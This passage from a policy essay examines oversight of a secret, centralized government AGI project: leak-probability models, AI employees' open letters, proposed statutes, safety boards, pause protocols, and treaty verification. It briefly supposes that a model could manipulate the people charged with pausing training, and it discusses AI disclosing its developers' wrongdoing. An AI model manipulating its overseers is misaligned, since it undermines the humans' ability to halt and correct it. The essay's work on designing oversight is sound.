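The size of the project strongly affects the chance of a leak. If each of N people has a chance q of disclosing the secret in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose each staff member independently has a 0.1 percent chance of disclosing the project in a given year. With 3,000 staff, the chance of at least one disclosure that year is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 percent. With 50 staff, it is about 5 percent in one year and about 22 percent over five years.

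Nobody has measured q for an AI project. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar model to estimate minimum values from three secrets that came out. The lowest was about 4 in a million per person per year, for the NSA internet surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed. The highest was about 2.5 in 10,000, for flawed forensic work at the FBI. At the FBI rate, a project with 3,000 staff would have a 52 percent chance of disclosure in a year, and one with 50 staff would have about a 1 percent chance. At the NSA rate, a project with 3,000 staff would have about a 1 percent chance.

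These estimates are very rough. Grimes deliberately set them low by counting everyone who might have known, including all 30,000 NSA employees. If only 300 of them knew enough to expose the surveillance, the estimate rises a hundredfold, to about 0.04 percent. The estimates may also be too high, because all three secrets came out, and secrets that last may involve people who are less likely to talk. The effect of the group's size is therefore more reliable than any of the percentages.

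The formula also assumes that people decide independently whether to talk, which is doubtful because colleagues share managers, surveillance and beliefs about whether their work is justified. Suppose there is an even chance that morale is good and nobody will talk, or that it is bad and each person has a 0.2 percent chance of talking in a given year. The average chance per person is still 0.1 percent, but the yearly chance of disclosure from 3,000 staff falls from 95 percent to about 50 percent. For 50 staff, the chance of disclosure barely changes. If the same pressures keep everyone quiet, a large workforce gives less protection than the formula predicts. A single shocking event could instead lead many people to speak at once.

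Automation would reduce N. If AI systems did the work of all but 50 of the 3,000 employees, the illustrative chance of disclosure would fall from 95 percent to 5 percent. Managers could also choose the 50 for their loyalty and use AI to monitor them, which would lower q. At the panel reported by Law Weekly, law professor Alan Rozenshtein warned that a president could use AI to check whether executive branch workers were following the president's priorities.

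An AI system might itself disclose wrongdoing. Kokotajlo lists as an unresolved question whether AI should alert the public or the government if its developers appear to have become corrupt. But a thousand copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, so they would not provide a thousand independent chances of disclosure. The people running the project would also decide how to train the model.

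### The employees' letter

AI company employees have shown they are willing to raise concerns in public. On 28 July 2026 they released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that initially listed 1,171 signatories, though Willison (2026) later reported 1,324. *Pacing the Frontier* says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

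A government that wanted thousands of experienced researchers for a secret project would probably have to hire some who share these concerns. But the letter is weak evidence that these researchers would leak secrets. The signatories revealed none, and many had little reason to fear retaliation, since Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed too. The government could also avoid hiring signatories and prosecute people who disclosed classified information.

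Another letter in 2026 is better evidence that staff would resist the government. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees urged their companies not to give in to military pressure for looser limits on AI use. They signed it after the Pentagon penalized Anthropic for refusing, while their own employers were reportedly negotiating to replace Anthropic.

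John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge". An employee who knows that a thousand colleagues are worried has less reason to feel alone in objecting. In a compartmented project, staff might never learn that another team shared their doubts.

### Deeks's statute and Patel's criticisms

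Leaks are an unreliable check on a small project, so overseers need other ways to learn about problems. Deeks proposes a framework statute that would restrict high-risk national security AI and forbid AI control of nuclear weapons. It would also require reports to Congress like those for covert action. Certain AI decisions would require notice, as the War Powers Resolution requires when a president sends forces into hostilities. She would also create a Joint Committee on AI in Congress and an independent expert board within the executive branch, possibly modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs.

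Patel, of the Brennan Center for Justice, thinks reporting to Congress would be an improvement but doubts that existing reporting models fit AI. The rules for covert action and war are written for separate events that officials can report, but a military AI system may run continuously. Legislators might need training data, case studies or simulations to assess a system, and they and their staff may lack the expertise to understand this material.

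Her objection to event-based notice is strongest for systems already in use. Development has clearer stages, so Congress could require notice before a project starts a very large training run, uses a new model in its own research or gives a model access to more systems. Expertise is harder to provide. A joint committee with cleared technical staff could provide it only if those staff could examine the models and question the researchers directly. The covert action rules already required reports in 2002, but the CIA gave the few legislators it briefed inaccurate information that they could not check.

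The committee's members would also have to want to investigate. Deeks acknowledges that Congress may have little interest in doing so, because both parties see AI as essential to competition with China. Pat Roberts's resistance to an inquiry in 2005 shows that a committee chairman can know about a program and still not investigate it.

Patel is also skeptical of technology companies as a check, because they promote AI for national security and often argue that regulation would slow innovation. Deeks said in September 2025 that she had become more pessimistic about the companies since starting the book. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that some companies will resist, but in a national project a company might be working under government command.

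In one of Patel's own examples, about secret law, Congress required officials to review important opinions of the foreign intelligence surveillance court for declassification, and the public has since learned how some surveillance programs work and whether agencies followed the rules. The same requirement could apply to legal opinions about an AI project. Outside lawyers could then find mistakes like those that survived in the interrogation memoranda, without learning how to build the model.

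### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development, but asks how to make a centralized project safer. The table lists the seven recommended features beside the failures they most closely address.

| Safety feature | Main requirements | Related failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular and emergency reports of dangerous capabilities; protected ways to dissent | CIA supervisors told staff not to put concerns in writing |
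| Pause protocols | Technical staff can halt training; longer halts need more senior approval | CIA headquarters overruled interrogators who wanted to stop |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts with legal power to approve or forbid training and internal use | The inspector general could only make recommendations |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team tests the safety practices and another estimates the risk | The CIA never properly assessed whether its techniques worked |
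| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rivals and plan for crises, including an internal power grab | No close parallel |
| Verification project | Researchers develop ways to check compliance with an AI treaty | The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI may do in research and increases oversight as it speeds up | No close parallel |

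The power to pause is probably the most useful change from the CIA's arrangements. CIA interrogators who objected had to persuade their superiors to stop. Under this plan, even a junior technical employee could stop a training run, and more senior people would have to justify restarting it. A designated official would carry out the order and would have no contact with the model, in case it had become good at manipulating people. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a spy could abuse this power to delay the project, but thinks requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit the damage.

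Before the project moved to a new stage, technical teams would have to present the board with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A supermajority of the board would have to approve the safety case. Board members would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as contractors working there, so they would not have to depend on the project's leaders for facts. The burden of proof would be on the project, whereas the CIA program continued even though nobody had shown that it worked.

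Some of the plan's weaknesses are scientific. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and that experts disagree about who is qualified to judge one. The report therefore concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A project created to beat China would face strong pressure to lower the standard for safety cases rather than pause.

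The board's independence is another weakness. Its suggested model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates that board's five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. But the dismissals of inspectors general in 2025 showed that statutory protections may not keep an overseer in office. Hastings-Woodhouse also leaves the general danger of concentrated power outside the report's scope, so the plan addresses Kokotajlo's fear of misaligned AI more fully than his fear of the people controlling it.

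### Public reports and protected disclosure

Kokotajlo would let many more people check an AI company's safety work. Under his proposal, once a company's systems reached certain scores, it would publish its best internal results on important capabilities. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to its internal models, publish an up-to-date safety case and let employees criticize that case in public without approval. He expects this to increase the brainpower devoted to checking safety by 10 to 1,000 times. The number is a guess, but the CIA record supports the reasoning behind it, since for years nobody outside a small group could challenge the agency's claims that its interrogations had saved lives.

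He accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions and that dangerous people might learn some things sooner. A government would also struggle to give 10,000 researchers access while protecting the project from espionage. It could more easily publish its safety standards, summaries of test results and its reasons for continuing after a warning. Even if the public fully approved of the project, officials would need to protect the weights and the most valuable training methods, but they would have much less reason to hide the rule for stopping.

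Published reports can also mislead if insiders are not allowed to contradict them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent process like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. A representative could present the objection to keep the employee anonymous. But the government's Office of Special Counsel calls the legal protection for people who use such channels "untested". Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for a risk that experts dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

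The duty to report serious dangers that Harris and Harris favor would also help by making silence risky for staff. Many CIA employees objected to what they saw, but going outside the agency carried a personal risk that silence did not. Reports would need to reach someone outside the president's control, such as a congressional committee, because Kokotajlo expects an informed president to side with the project. Even then, disclosure may achieve little if the recipients ignore it, as happened with the newspaper stories of 2002.

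### A treaty that depends on norms

If governments agreed to limit advanced AI, relying on each other's officials to respect the agreement would be risky. The CIA secretly broke the ban on torture despite a treaty, a criminal statute and its own handbook. An AI treaty would start with much less existing law and policy behind it. Patel notes that the UN took 18 years after the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to approve the text of its covenant on civil and political rights, which took effect ten years later. Governments may not have that long to establish an AI treaty, because some developers expect to automate AI research soon.

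Hendrycks and colleagues argue that treaties without verification are ineffective. In the model of an official who violates a norm when B > pC + M, a weaker norm (lower M) requires a higher chance of exposure (p) to deter a violation. With B at 10 and C at 40, for example, lowering M from 5 to 1 raises the required chance from 12.5 to 22.5 percent.

Large data centers are hard to hide, which would give inspectors an advantage they would have lacked against Biopreparat. But inspectors would also need reliable records of how operators used the chips inside, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests research on monitoring energy use and on controls built into the chips, though these methods still need development.

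Inspectors would also have to protect legitimate secrets. The United States objected to inspections for biological weapons partly because they might expose such secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss AI systems that could check compliance while keeping the underlying information confidential. People from both sides would need to test such a system so that each government could trust that the other had not tampered with it.

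Machines could not replace every other source of evidence. Defectors provided the proof of Biopreparat, and a highly automated AI project would have fewer potential defectors. A treaty should therefore give inspectors the right to interview staff privately and to visit quickly after a suspicious event, which no outsider could do after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. It would also need consequences that the accused government could not veto.

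Some of this work could begin before a treaty exists. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes putting the verification project in a national laboratory, such as Sandia, outside the core AGI project. Verification tools are less sensitive than powerful models, so the researchers would need less secrecy and could develop the tools with other countries.
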